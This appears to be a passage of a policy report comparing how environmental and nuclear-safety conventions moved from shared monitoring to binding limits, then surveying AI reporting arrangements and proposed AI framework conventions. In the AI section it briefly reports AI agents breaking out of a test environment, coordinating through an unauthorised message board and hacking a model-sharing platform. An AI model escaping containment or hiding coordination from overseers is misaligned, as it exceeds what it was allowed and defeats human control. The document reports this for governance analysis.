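The main dispute was over old reactors. Hibbs reports that the United States and other countries with ageing plants feared they would have to close them because modern safety features would cost too much or would not fit. For years, European governments had made owners upgrade their plants, in electricity markets where owners could recover the cost more easily. American regulators had relied more on cheaper measures, which they considered effective.

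Companies that sold reactors lobbied their governments to ensure that a new rule would not favour a competitor's design. The American AP1000 keeps molten fuel inside the reactor vessel after a severe accident, while the French EPR catches it in a structure outside the vessel.

Other objections concerned the treaty process. The Reuters report *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) quotes an American official who thought ratification would distract governments from getting every party to take part fully in the reviews. Some diplomats also worried that a more punitive convention would deter already reluctant countries. Russia opposed the amendment too, although it had earlier wanted compulsory standards. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2015), the head of its delegation welcomed that the parties had avoided a split.

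The parties could well have split over the amendment. The convention then had 77 parties, so adopting the amendment by vote would have required 52 of them, and bringing it into force would have required 58 ratifications. Even then, it would have bound only the parties that ratified it. *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, by the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, explains that the countries willing to accept the amendment mostly had no nuclear plants or already had similar rules at home. If the United States, China and India had not ratified it, a large share of the world's reactors would have been exempt.

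Switzerland therefore did not insist on a vote. The working group had already concluded that consensus was impossible, and the diplomatic conference adopted the declaration in a single day, 9 February 2015. Switzerland's regulator called the declaration a success because it applied to everyone and the parties would examine it in their reviews, while France's regulator considered it a setback because it created no new legal obligations.

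Cost was probably the main obstacle, and sovereignty made it harder to overcome. Governments had no agreed measure of safety, but they could have made the agency's detailed standards binding. The governments that wanted stricter rules also had little to offer those that would have to pay for them.

### Whether peer review improved safety

Officials who take part in the reviews generally think the reviews help. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) surveyed 64 parties. The 32 that replied operated more than 92 per cent of the world's reactors, and nearly all of them found the convention useful. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said it had influenced their governments to make their regulators more independent, and American officials agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits after other countries asked about them.

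But the respondents were officials judging a process they ran, and they did so a year before Fukushima. Half of them thought the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful. The convention also did not close the most dangerous reactors. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut eight Soviet-designed reactors because the EU made this a condition of membership. Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type in 2010.

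Counting accidents cannot settle the question, because severe ones are so rare. If each of 437 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the expected number would be

437 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.044 a year,

or about one in 23 years. If peer review halved the risk, there would be one in about 46 years. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in the three decades since the convention entered into force.

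Scholars also disagree about how well the convention works. Cavoski (2013) finds its preventive monitoring ineffective and recommends changing the safety rules themselves. Chirtes (2025), in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety for Nuclear Power Plants*, emphasises that the parties adapted by changing their review procedures and guidance but not the treaty. Fukushima is strong evidence that peer review could miss a serious weakness or fail to correct it, but the convention may still have improved some regulators.

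### Biodiversity: targets without binding limits

The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature in June 1992 and entered into force in December 1993. It has 196 parties, but the United States never ratified it. Parties must prepare national strategies, monitor important species and habitats, and report on what they have done. Many of these duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

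Unlike the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Convention on Biological Diversity provides for protocols. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, lets countries assess the risks of living genetically modified organisms before deciding whether to import them. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010, deals with genetic resources. For example, a company that wants to develop a drug from a plant found in another country may need that country's consent and have to share the benefits. Both protocols regulate exchanges between countries, but neither limits how much forest a country may clear or how many species it may lose.

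Governments have used non-binding targets for those losses. In 2002 they promised "a significant reduction" in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010, without saying how large it should be. The third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, the convention's own assessment in 2010, found that they had missed the target. None of the 21 supporting targets had definitely been met worldwide.

That October, in Nagoya, governments adopted 20 more precise targets for 2020, the Aichi targets. One was to protect 17 per cent of the world's land and 10 per cent of its seas. The fifth *Outlook*, published in 2020, found that governments had fully met none of the targets and partly met six. National reports were more positive, showing more than a third of countries' own targets on track. But fewer than a quarter of the national targets matched the Aichi targets well in scope and ambition, so a government could meet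 its own targets even if the Aichi targets were missed.

### The 2022 framework and its indicators

In December 2022 the parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with 23 targets for 2030. The best known is to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea, but no country has a legal duty to protect a particular share.

The framework's main change to reporting was a common set of "headline" indicators for every national report. They include the area of natural ecosystems, the share of land and sea that is protected, and the Red List Index, which tracks how close groups of species are to extinction. For some policies, governments answer yes-or-no questions instead. Other indicators are optional. Parties completed the details in Rome in February 2025.

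Governments had until 28 February 2026 to submit their seventh national reports, the first under these rules. The parties planned to use them in a global review at their conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, and the next reports are due in 2029. Governments had been slow to submit revised national strategies, an earlier step, and only 44 of the 196 parties had done so by the end of the Cali conference in November 2024.

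The lack of a common measure is a more serious obstacle for biodiversity than for nuclear safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a hectare of rainforest is not equivalent to a hectare of moorland. Counting extinctions would reveal the loss too late, and scientists have not identified most species.

Governments can set binding limits without a perfect measure of biodiversity. A 2024 EU law, for example, requires member states to restore at least 30 per cent of listed habitats in poor condition by 2030. Sovereignty and cost therefore also help explain why the Convention on Biological Diversity has no numerical limits. The forests and farmland lie within national borders, and the convention affirms each state's right to exploit its own resources. Many of the richest ecosystems are in developing countries, which would lose income by leaving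 them alone and have asked rich countries to pay more of the cost. There was also more demand for rules on trade and profit-sharing than for numerical limits, because each side could gain something from the other.

### The case for reporting without limits

A convention can be useful without setting a limit. Preparing a report makes officials examine their safety rules, and questions from other countries can support a regulator against a reluctant ministry or company. A convention can also contribute to enforceable EU law, as happened with air pollution. The EU based its 2009 directive on nuclear safety partly on the nuclear convention's obligations.

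The evidence for biodiversity is less direct. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993. Protected areas, captive breeding and the removal of invasive predators saved these species. The convention may have helped attract money and attention to such work, but the estimate does not show how much of the work would have happened without the convention.

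A weaker treaty may also attract more members. Since governments dropped the Swiss amendment, 21 more parties have joined the nuclear convention, including Egypt, which is building its first nuclear plant. Egypt now has to report on the project and answer other governments' questions while it can still change how it builds and regulates the plant.

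## What the cases show about the step from monitoring to limits

Governments reported to one another under all five conventions, but only the three on the atmosphere led to binding limits. The table compares conditions that might explain the difference. "Substitutes" here means any practical way to avoid the harm, such as another chemical or a filter.

| Convention | Measured quantity | Who measured it | Main sources | Substitutes | Penalty for staying out | Result |
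|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 1979 | Sulphur in air and rain, later other pollutants | National stations and EMEP's centres | Power stations emitted about half of the sulphur | Desulphurisation equipment, natural gas | Criticism only | 30 per cent sulphur cut in 1985, national ceilings from 1994 |
| Ozone, 1985 | Ozone and CFCs in the air, CFC production and trade | Research agencies for the air, governments for production | A small number of chemical companies | Ready for spray cans, several years away for other uses | Loss of trade in the chemicals | 50 per cent cut in 1987, later a phase-out |
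| Climate, 1992 | Carbon dioxide in the air, estimated national emissions | Research stations for the air, governments for emissions | Millions of power stations, vehicles, farms and buildings | Expensive for most uses in 1997 | None | Limits for industrialised countries in 1997, self-chosen targets since 2015 |
| Nuclear safety, 1994 | No common measure of safety | Governments describe their own plants | A few hundred reactors | Upgrades, often costly in old plants | None | Non-binding declaration in 2015 |
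| Biodiversity, 1992 | Species, habitats and protected areas | Governments and scientists | Countless farmers, loggers, fishers and builders | Few ways to use land without changing it | None | Non-binding targets |

No single condition explains the results. The world has only a few hundred reactors, yet governments with nuclear plants rejected even a fairly mild amendment. The air pollution convention led to limits even though countries that stayed out faced nothing worse than criticism. The ozone case combined a small number of producers, the prospect of substitutes and a trade penalty, and five cases are too few to separate their effects.

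In the three fields with limits, negotiators also had a common unit, tonnes of a particular gas. A unit makes it possible to write a limit, but governments may still refuse to accept one. Governments could count greenhouse gases in 1992, but most of the world's emissions have never been under a binding international limit.

### How long the first limits took

Governments agreed on the first limits about 5.7 years after signing the air pollution convention, 2.5 years after signing the ozone convention and 5.6 years after adopting the climate convention. The limits entered into force 7.8, 3.8 and 12.8 years after those same dates. The Kyoto Protocol therefore took about as long to negotiate as the sulphur protocol, but it took more than seven years to get enough ratifications, compared with about two for sulphur.

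Villalobos and Maas measure the gap from a convention's entry into force to its protocol's, which widens the contrast. By this measure, the gap was only four months for ozone but eleven years for Kyoto, and ten and twenty-one years respectively for the biodiversity protocols on modified organisms and genetic resources. The ozone gap is so short partly because the Vienna Convention itself took three and a half years to enter into force.

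Long records of measurement did not bring limits sooner. Scientists sampled Europe's rain for 38 years before the sulphur protocol, measured ozone at Halley Bay for 31 years before the Montreal Protocol, and measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously for 39 years before the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto had the least effect of the three on the problem it addressed.

### What monitoring contributed

Evidence of harm did the most to start negotiations, but it rarely led a government to act unless the harm was in its own country. West Germany did not agree to cut its sulphur emissions until it feared for its own forests, even though lakes were dying in Scandinavia. Forecasts of skin cancer gave the United States a similar reason to act on CFCs. Most of this evidence came from outside the conventions' own programmes. The German soil experiments, the Halley Bay measurements and the 1974 work on chlorine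 would all have been done without a treaty.

Showing who caused the harm had less effect at first. The source-receptor matrix gave Norway and Sweden a better case against Britain, but it gave Britain no reason to pay. It became much more useful in 1994, when negotiators set a separate ceiling for each country. CFCs and greenhouse gases mix around the world, so the damage doesn't depend on where the gas ends up. For these gases, negotiators had to rely on production and emission records instead.

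There is little sign that governments waited for reliable verification before they accepted a limit. They let the Soviet Union report calculated flows without a map of its emissions, and they allowed countries to estimate their CFC production for 1986. They signed Kyoto four years before completing its accounting rules. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that theories of cooperation often assume international institutions supply information about compliance, but that scholars have rarely specified how. These five conventions depended mainly on governments' own reports, whereas the body that oversees the nuclear non-proliferation treaty sends inspectors. Verification proved useful later, when scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China about thirty years after the Montreal Protocol.

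Trust in shared figures helped when governments disagreed about the facts. The comparison of ozone forecasts in Würzburg in 1987 probably helped change the European Community's position, although American trade threats were growing at the same time. Trust did much less to settle disputes over cost. Years of peer review did not make governments with old reactors willing to pay for stricter rules.

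None of the first limits was based on a measured threshold of harm. Officials chose the 30 per cent sulphur cut by estimating what desulphurisation equipment could achieve, while the 50 per cent cut in CFCs and the 5 per cent cut under Kyoto came from bargaining. The data did show that some cuts were too small. The 1987 limit on CFCs, for instance, would not have stopped the gases from accumulating.

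Measurements influenced later limits much more directly than the first ones. Maps of critical loads helped set the 1994 sulphur ceilings, and the 1989 ozone assessment led governments to agree to a phase-out the following year. Climate negotiators had a comparable scientific assessment and increasingly detailed emissions inventories, yet they moved away from treaty limits. Better data can support a stricter limit, but governments still have to be willing to adopt one.

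### High compliance and shallow commitments

Every party to the 1985 sulphur protocol met its target, and all 36 countries that took part in the whole of Kyoto's first period formally complied. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, warn against treating such records as proof of success. If most treaties have little depth, meaning they ask for little that states would not have done anyway, compliance will be high even if the treaties have little effect on what states do.

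They compare treaties to pieces of music. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to negotiate and sign, and they tend to avoid commitments they expect to break.

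Deeper treaties usually need stronger enforcement because a state saves more by cheating on them. Suppose a state gains G by cheating once, loses L in each year of punishment and values each year at δ times the year before. A punishment lasting T years is large enough to deter cheating if

G < L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

If G is 10, L is 6 and δ is 0.95, the state loses 5.7 from one year of punishment, which is too little to outweigh G. It loses 11.1 from two years, which is enough. If the treaty becomes more demanding and G doubles while L stays the same, the punishment must last four years.

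Downs and colleagues apply this reasoning to two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent reduction in tariffs. But as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, so even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

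The air pollution and climate records partly fit this argument. The Soviet Union's sulphur target and Russia's Kyoto target required little or nothing extra, whereas Canada's Kyoto target would have required a real change, and Canada withdrew. But Japan, Spain and several other countries covered their excess emissions with units from elsewhere even though Kyoto's penalty was weak. The amounts were small, but a government concerned only with avoiding punishment might not have bothered.

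*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a broader test, in which Downs and two colleagues examined 50 environmental treaties that the United States had signed. They found that 35 had no enforcement provisions beyond, at most, non-binding arbitration. Ten specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and the other five were too vague to classify. Treaties with greater depth also tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

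This is weaker evidence than the number suggests. The researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each treaty was created, so a switch from coal to gas could count as depth even if it would have happened without the treaty. The correlation also doesn't show that enforcement produced the change, because governments may attach stronger penalties to treaties they already intend to carry out. Downs calls the measure crude and says a better test would compare equally deep treaties with and without enforcement, but there are too few suitable pairs.

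The rules on oil pollution from ships are a more concrete example. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were often several times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Port officials could inspect the tanks, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Because easier inspection and stronger penalties arrived together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more, but Downs and colleagues argue convincingly that inspection alone would not have been enough.

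### The managerial reply

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the view of the managerial school, which Downs and his colleagues were criticising. It argues that states tend to keep their agreements and that many breaches are not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack money or trained staff, or economic conditions may change. In such cases, the paper argues, negotiation, technical help and greater openness are more useful than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective.

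"On Compliance" predates the 1996 criticism but partly answers it. The paper treats the tendency to comply as a working assumption and doesn't claim to have measured a high rate of compliance. It argues that nobody can measure the rate, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. One reason it gives for the assumption is that officials cannot recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each day, so they normally follow the rules already in place.

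Chayes and Chayes also argue that governments can discover or change their interests while negotiating. The State Department had to clear its position on the Vienna Convention with nine other American agencies and councils, so officials with different aims had a chance to influence it. If they are right, a treaty may look shallow because the talks had already changed a government's plans, though this is as hard to test here as it was for the air pollution convention.

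Countries can comply fully with a treaty without solving the problem it addresses. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale populations collapsed because the quotas were too high. The 1987 limits on CFCs were also too weak, but governments tightened them before most took effect.

Russia's late phase-out of CFCs fits the managerial account fairly well because foreign money paid for much of it, although the parties also restricted Russia's exports. The illegal production of CFC-11 in China is harder to explain as confusion or a shortage of money, because the producers were selling a banned product for profit.

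Weak policing may still have contributed to the Chinese case, which would count as a lack of capacity. But Downs argues that governments partly choose their own capacity. For instance, ministers tend to supervise officials more closely after a scandal. China's crackdown after scientists published their measurements is consistent with his view, although no formal sanction followed. Publicity may have been enough of a penalty here, at least when combined with inspections and the prospect of further measurements.

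Relying on work by Scott Barrett, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, Downs and colleagues also describe the Montreal Protocol as shallow. That description fits the United States better than the reluctant European Community, and it does not cover the later phase-out in developing countries. The protocol included trade sanctions, so it is a poor example of what states achieve without enforcement.

### Why a state might stay out

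Penalties for breaking a limit do not apply to states that never accepted it. Britain did not ratify the 1985 sulphur protocol, and the United States did not ratify Kyoto, so neither was in breach. Barrett studied this problem using game theory, which models how each state's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose there are ten identical states. Cutting pollution costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that cuts alone would lose 7. If k states join a treaty to cut, each member receives 3k − 10, while each outsider receives 3k.

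| Number of members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders |

Four states can gain by cutting together, since each receives 12 in benefits and pays 10. If one left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 2, so each state has a reason to stay.

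A fifth state has no such reason to join. It already receives 12 from the four members' cuts, and would get 5 if it joined. Every state would be better off if all ten cut, but without further incentives membership stops at four. The ten states then gain 80 in total, compared with 200 if they all joined.

The fifth state would lose 7 by joining, so a penalty of more than 7 on outsiders makes joining worthwhile. The same is true for each state after it. Once all ten have joined, no state is penalized, although the threat must remain credible.

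Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-parties worked roughly this way. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* lists broad adherence as one of three main issues in the negotiations.

A trade penalty becomes stronger as more states join. Suppose, in the example, that a state outside loses 1 for every member it cannot trade with. With four members, the penalty is 4, too small to attract a fifth. It exceeds 7 only once there are eight members, and the last two states then have reason to join. The original four would therefore need another way to attract the next four.

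The Montreal negotiators dealt with this partly by delaying the protocol's entry into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. By the time the trade rule began to apply, countries representing most of the market had joined. Kyoto had a similar threshold based on emissions but no trade penalty. After the United States refused to ratify, the threshold mainly strengthened Russia's bargaining position. The United States still benefited from other countries' cuts and lost no trade by staying out.

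Copying the Montreal rule for Kyoto would have been much harder. CFCs went into a limited range of products, whereas companies release greenhouse gases when they make almost anything. Restrictions could have disrupted most trade with the United States and hurt Kyoto's members too. Even in Montreal, negotiators postponed a decision on goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

### What the model leaves out

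Real states differ in how much they gain from their own cuts. A state that would gain 11 from its own cut instead of 3 would make the cut without a treaty. The United States was in this position on CFCs, if the official estimates were right. Britain was closer to the opposite position on sulphur, because the wind carried much of its sulphur to other countries, which would therefore get much of the benefit of any cut.

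The cost can also change. If a new technology reduced it from 10 to 2, every state would cut its pollution voluntarily, since each would gain 3. Downs cites the Montreal Protocol as a case where such changes drove cooperation, since American companies developed substitutes and then had reason to support a ban. But DuPont had said in 1986 that it needed regulation to create a market for substitutes, so the expectation of a limit helped to lower the cost of meeting it.

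Payments can also bring states in. When nine states are members, the tenth would lose 7 by joining, but its reduction would give the other nine a total benefit of 27. They could pay it 8, less than 1 each, and everyone would gain. The Multilateral Fund was a similar bargain with developing countries. Payments work less well if existing members threaten to leave unless they are paid too.

The model also assumes that states will carry out a penalty even if it damages their own trade, and that everyone can see who has cut pollution. In this account, monitoring matters most for the second assumption, because members cannot penalize cheats they cannot identify. States that have failed to ratify are easier to identify, which may explain why governments could design a strong trade rule in 1987 before they had reliable production data from every country.

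### Whether a framework is a sign of stalemate

Matz-Lück is less hopeful about the two-step approach. According to Villalobos and Maas, she argues that the need for a framework convention already indicates political stalemate, so negotiations on any specific and enforceable protocol are likely to be long and difficult. If she is right, the convention only postpones the disagreement.

The air pollution and climate conventions largely support her. Governments signed both without limits because important polluters refused to accept any. Britain still refused the sulphur limit six years later, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. After more than thirty years, the parties to the biodiversity convention have not agreed on a binding limit for the loss of species or habitats.

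The ozone convention is the main counterexample. Its negotiators were also deadlocked in 1985, but they disagreed mainly about whether to ban CFCs in spray cans or cap production. That dispute was easier to resolve than one over whether to have controls at all. In *International Environmental Regimes*, Gehring describes environmental cooperation as growing in response to new science and better pollution controls. Both helped end the ozone stalemate, as did the American threat to restrict trade.

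The design of the conventions may also have made a difference. The conference of the parties to the Vienna Convention can adopt both research programmes and protocols (text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), so new findings go to a body that can act on them. The nuclear safety convention has no procedure for adding protocols, but the biodiversity convention does, so the procedure alone cannot overcome opposition to a limit.

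An alternative is to begin with a small group of states that will accept strict rules, then admit others. Downs and his colleagues compared seven such agreements with 14 that started with broad membership, soft duties and weak enforcement. The typical small agreement achieved significantly more, even after the researchers allowed for its size. The small agreements also expanded, and their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. Nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.

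The comparison is limited because states willing to accept strict rules may have been planning to act already, and because seven agreements are a small sample. Starting with a few members is also only worthwhile if they can gain substantially without the others. Still, the results make it harder to argue that governments must begin with a broad, weak treaty and wait for it to become stronger.

The sulphur protocol combined both methods. Ten countries made a stricter pledge outside the 1979 convention, then turned it into a protocol to the convention without waiting for Britain or the United States. A framework convention does not have to let the most reluctant governments block what the others do next, though Matz-Lück may well be right that it often begins in stalemate.

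## AI: what states already report and the framework conventions proposed

No framework convention on AI is in force, so no AI treaty yet obliges governments to report to one another. They still share a fair amount of information, nearly all of it voluntarily, and much of it comes from the companies that build the systems. Governments concluded one treaty through the Council of Europe in 2024, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. In autumn 2026, several governments and the UN Secretary-General asked for more, and Singapore raised the idea of a UN framework convention. The United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

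### Who reports what to whom

The table shows the main arrangements in December 2026. A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable at the time.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews of existing research | All UN members | Nobody has to supply data |
| Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | Their views and priorities | One another | No |
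| Hiroshima process | AI companies | How they manage risks | The OECD, which publishes the answers | No |
| Joint testing | National AI safety institutes | Results of tests on the same models | One another | No |
| Singapore's pilot (proposed) | Participating countries | Serious incidents and near misses | One another | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU | Large training runs and serious incidents | The European Commission | Yes |
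| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Governments | How they apply the treaty | The conference of the parties | Yes, for parties |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research, much as the IPCC does on climate change. It presented its first annual report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite some of its figures in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The panel also looked at AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The size of the software tasks they can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If the doubling continues at that rate, agents will be able to handle tasks roughly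 three to eight times as large by the next annual report.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel also publishes shorter briefs. One from September 2026 describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

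The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting and has no reporting system. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs published a summary in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs are to work towards common understandings on priorities at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

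The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, collects information from companies. Its code of conduct asks them to identify, assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Companies can volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they do this, but the OECD does not check their answers against outside evidence. G7 governments updated the questionnaire in May 2026. A month later in Évian, France, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, but none of the leaders' nine declarations there mentioned the process.

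National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, come closest to monitoring. Governments agreed to form a network of them at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and mentions the network's joint tests of frontier models. In the first exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore found that small differences in method could change the results. European laboratories had a similar problem with rain samples until they began testing themselves against one another. The institutes also rely on companies for access to their models. The American institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

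The OECD also counts AI incidents, and its figures rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report. But the OECD finds these incidents in news stories, so journalists' growing interest in AI may explain part of the rise.

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents more systematically. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to share, then exchange the information securely. They would include near misses, as aviation investigators do. Wong pointed out that what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers. He presented the pilot as a way to find practical difficulties before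 anyone considered a wider system.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The Act gives governments outside the EU no right to see these reports.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the text, which calls for measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and for tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether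 to ban certain uses. The treaty sets no numerical limit, but its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and companies. These reports would describe laws and policies, and need not contain measurements of AI systems. The conference of the parties has no fixed timetable and meets when the Council's Secretary General thinks it necessary, or when the Council's Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks, whereas the air pollution convention's Executive Body has to meet every year.

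The treaty also has large exemptions:

- It does not cover national defence.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these should still respect international law.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For companies that are not working for public authorities, each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

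The last exemption matters a lot for frontier models, since private companies build most of them. The research exemption could also cover months of training and internal testing. A test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026 might well fall under the treaty, but a government might not realise this until something had gone wrong.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces the exemptions to negotiations that the European Commission and the United States dominated. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that governments should have to opt in. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration did not want the treaty to get ahead of domestic law.

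The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because governments that abused human rights would then find it harder to join. EU member states insisted on leaving it out, as they had in the AI Act, and the United States gave way. Campaign groups objected to both exemptions. Companies largely limited their input because they saw early on that the treaty would impose no new direct duties on them.

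The convention requires little new of the EU. Hoxtell found that European officials knew compliance with the AI Act would satisfy their obligations, and were willing to accept a looser text to attract more countries. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026. The treaty's page in the Dutch government's database, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, includes the EU's declaration that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. But the EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months.

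The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI treaty after Albania signed in June. They include the United States, which signed under President Biden but has not ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. By the start of September, only the EU had ratified, and it is not a member.

Villalobos and Maas criticise the treaty for focusing less on the risks of advanced models and mostly repeating duties that states already have. They also doubt that it will attract many more countries, because outsiders can join only with the parties' unanimous consent and had little part in writing it.

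### The hybrid proposal

Villalobos and Maas propose a separate treaty, open to all countries, with general duties on disputed matters and detailed ones where governments already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a similar mix.

The proposed convention would cover prohibited uses of AI, safety standards, scientific assessment, joint research, emergencies and benefit sharing. Its proponents fear that governments will otherwise form two blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on safety rules loose enough to protect their lead, while China might gather developing countries around a treaty with strong duties to share benefits and reduce risks. A single convention could give both groups something they want.

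It would also leave time to learn. When a technology is new, regulators do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they find out, it may be too widely used to change easily (the Collingridge dilemma). Later protocols could take account of what governments had learned. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge the danger that some governments might do only the minimum that the vague duties required and put off more urgent measures.

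For this reason, they want the convention itself to contain specific obligations wherever governments agree, with an institution that can verify compliance immediately. If that is politically impossible, the treaty could start with a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol.

As evidence of agreement, they cite 2024 UN resolutions calling for safe and trustworthy AI that benefits everyone. They also see growing support for banning some kinds of AI, such as highly advanced systems that can make long-range plans, might pursue aims their developers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse.

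This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Governments could support the resolutions without agreeing on what counts as safe. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on long-range planning could affect products already in use, depending on how negotiators worded it.

The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and let them add others. Deadlines can help start negotiations, as the climate convention's review clause did in Berlin in 1995, but they cannot make governments agree.

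Governments would have economic incentives to comply. Access to other countries' markets could depend on meeting international standards for managing risk, and access to some benefits of AI on following the treaty's rules. Villalobos and Maas compare this with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology. They think market access could lead even countries outside the treaty to follow its standards.

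### A convention with nine possible protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the strict rules in a protocol instead. The convention would state an aim and principles, and set up a conference of the parties and procedures for further negotiations. The paper suggests leaving most other institutions to the protocols so that governments can agree on the convention quickly.

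They list nine possible protocols. Three concern the benefits of AI: wider access to it, its use for public goods such as vaccines, and a fairer distribution of the income it generates. Four concern public safety risks, concentrations of power, extremely persuasive AI, and military use. The other two would create ways for the world to make decisions about future AI and to discuss systems that might match human abilities or become sentient.

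The public safety protocol would come first, because a disaster could kill millions of people, might be possible within a few years and would threaten every country. It would divide AI systems into four tiers according to their risk to the world:

1. Systems with negligible risk would need no common international rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk would require licences under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
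3. Only an international laboratory could develop and run systems with a higher but still tolerable risk.
4. Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. Parties would have to enforce the rules in their own territory and allow monitoring of AI facilities.

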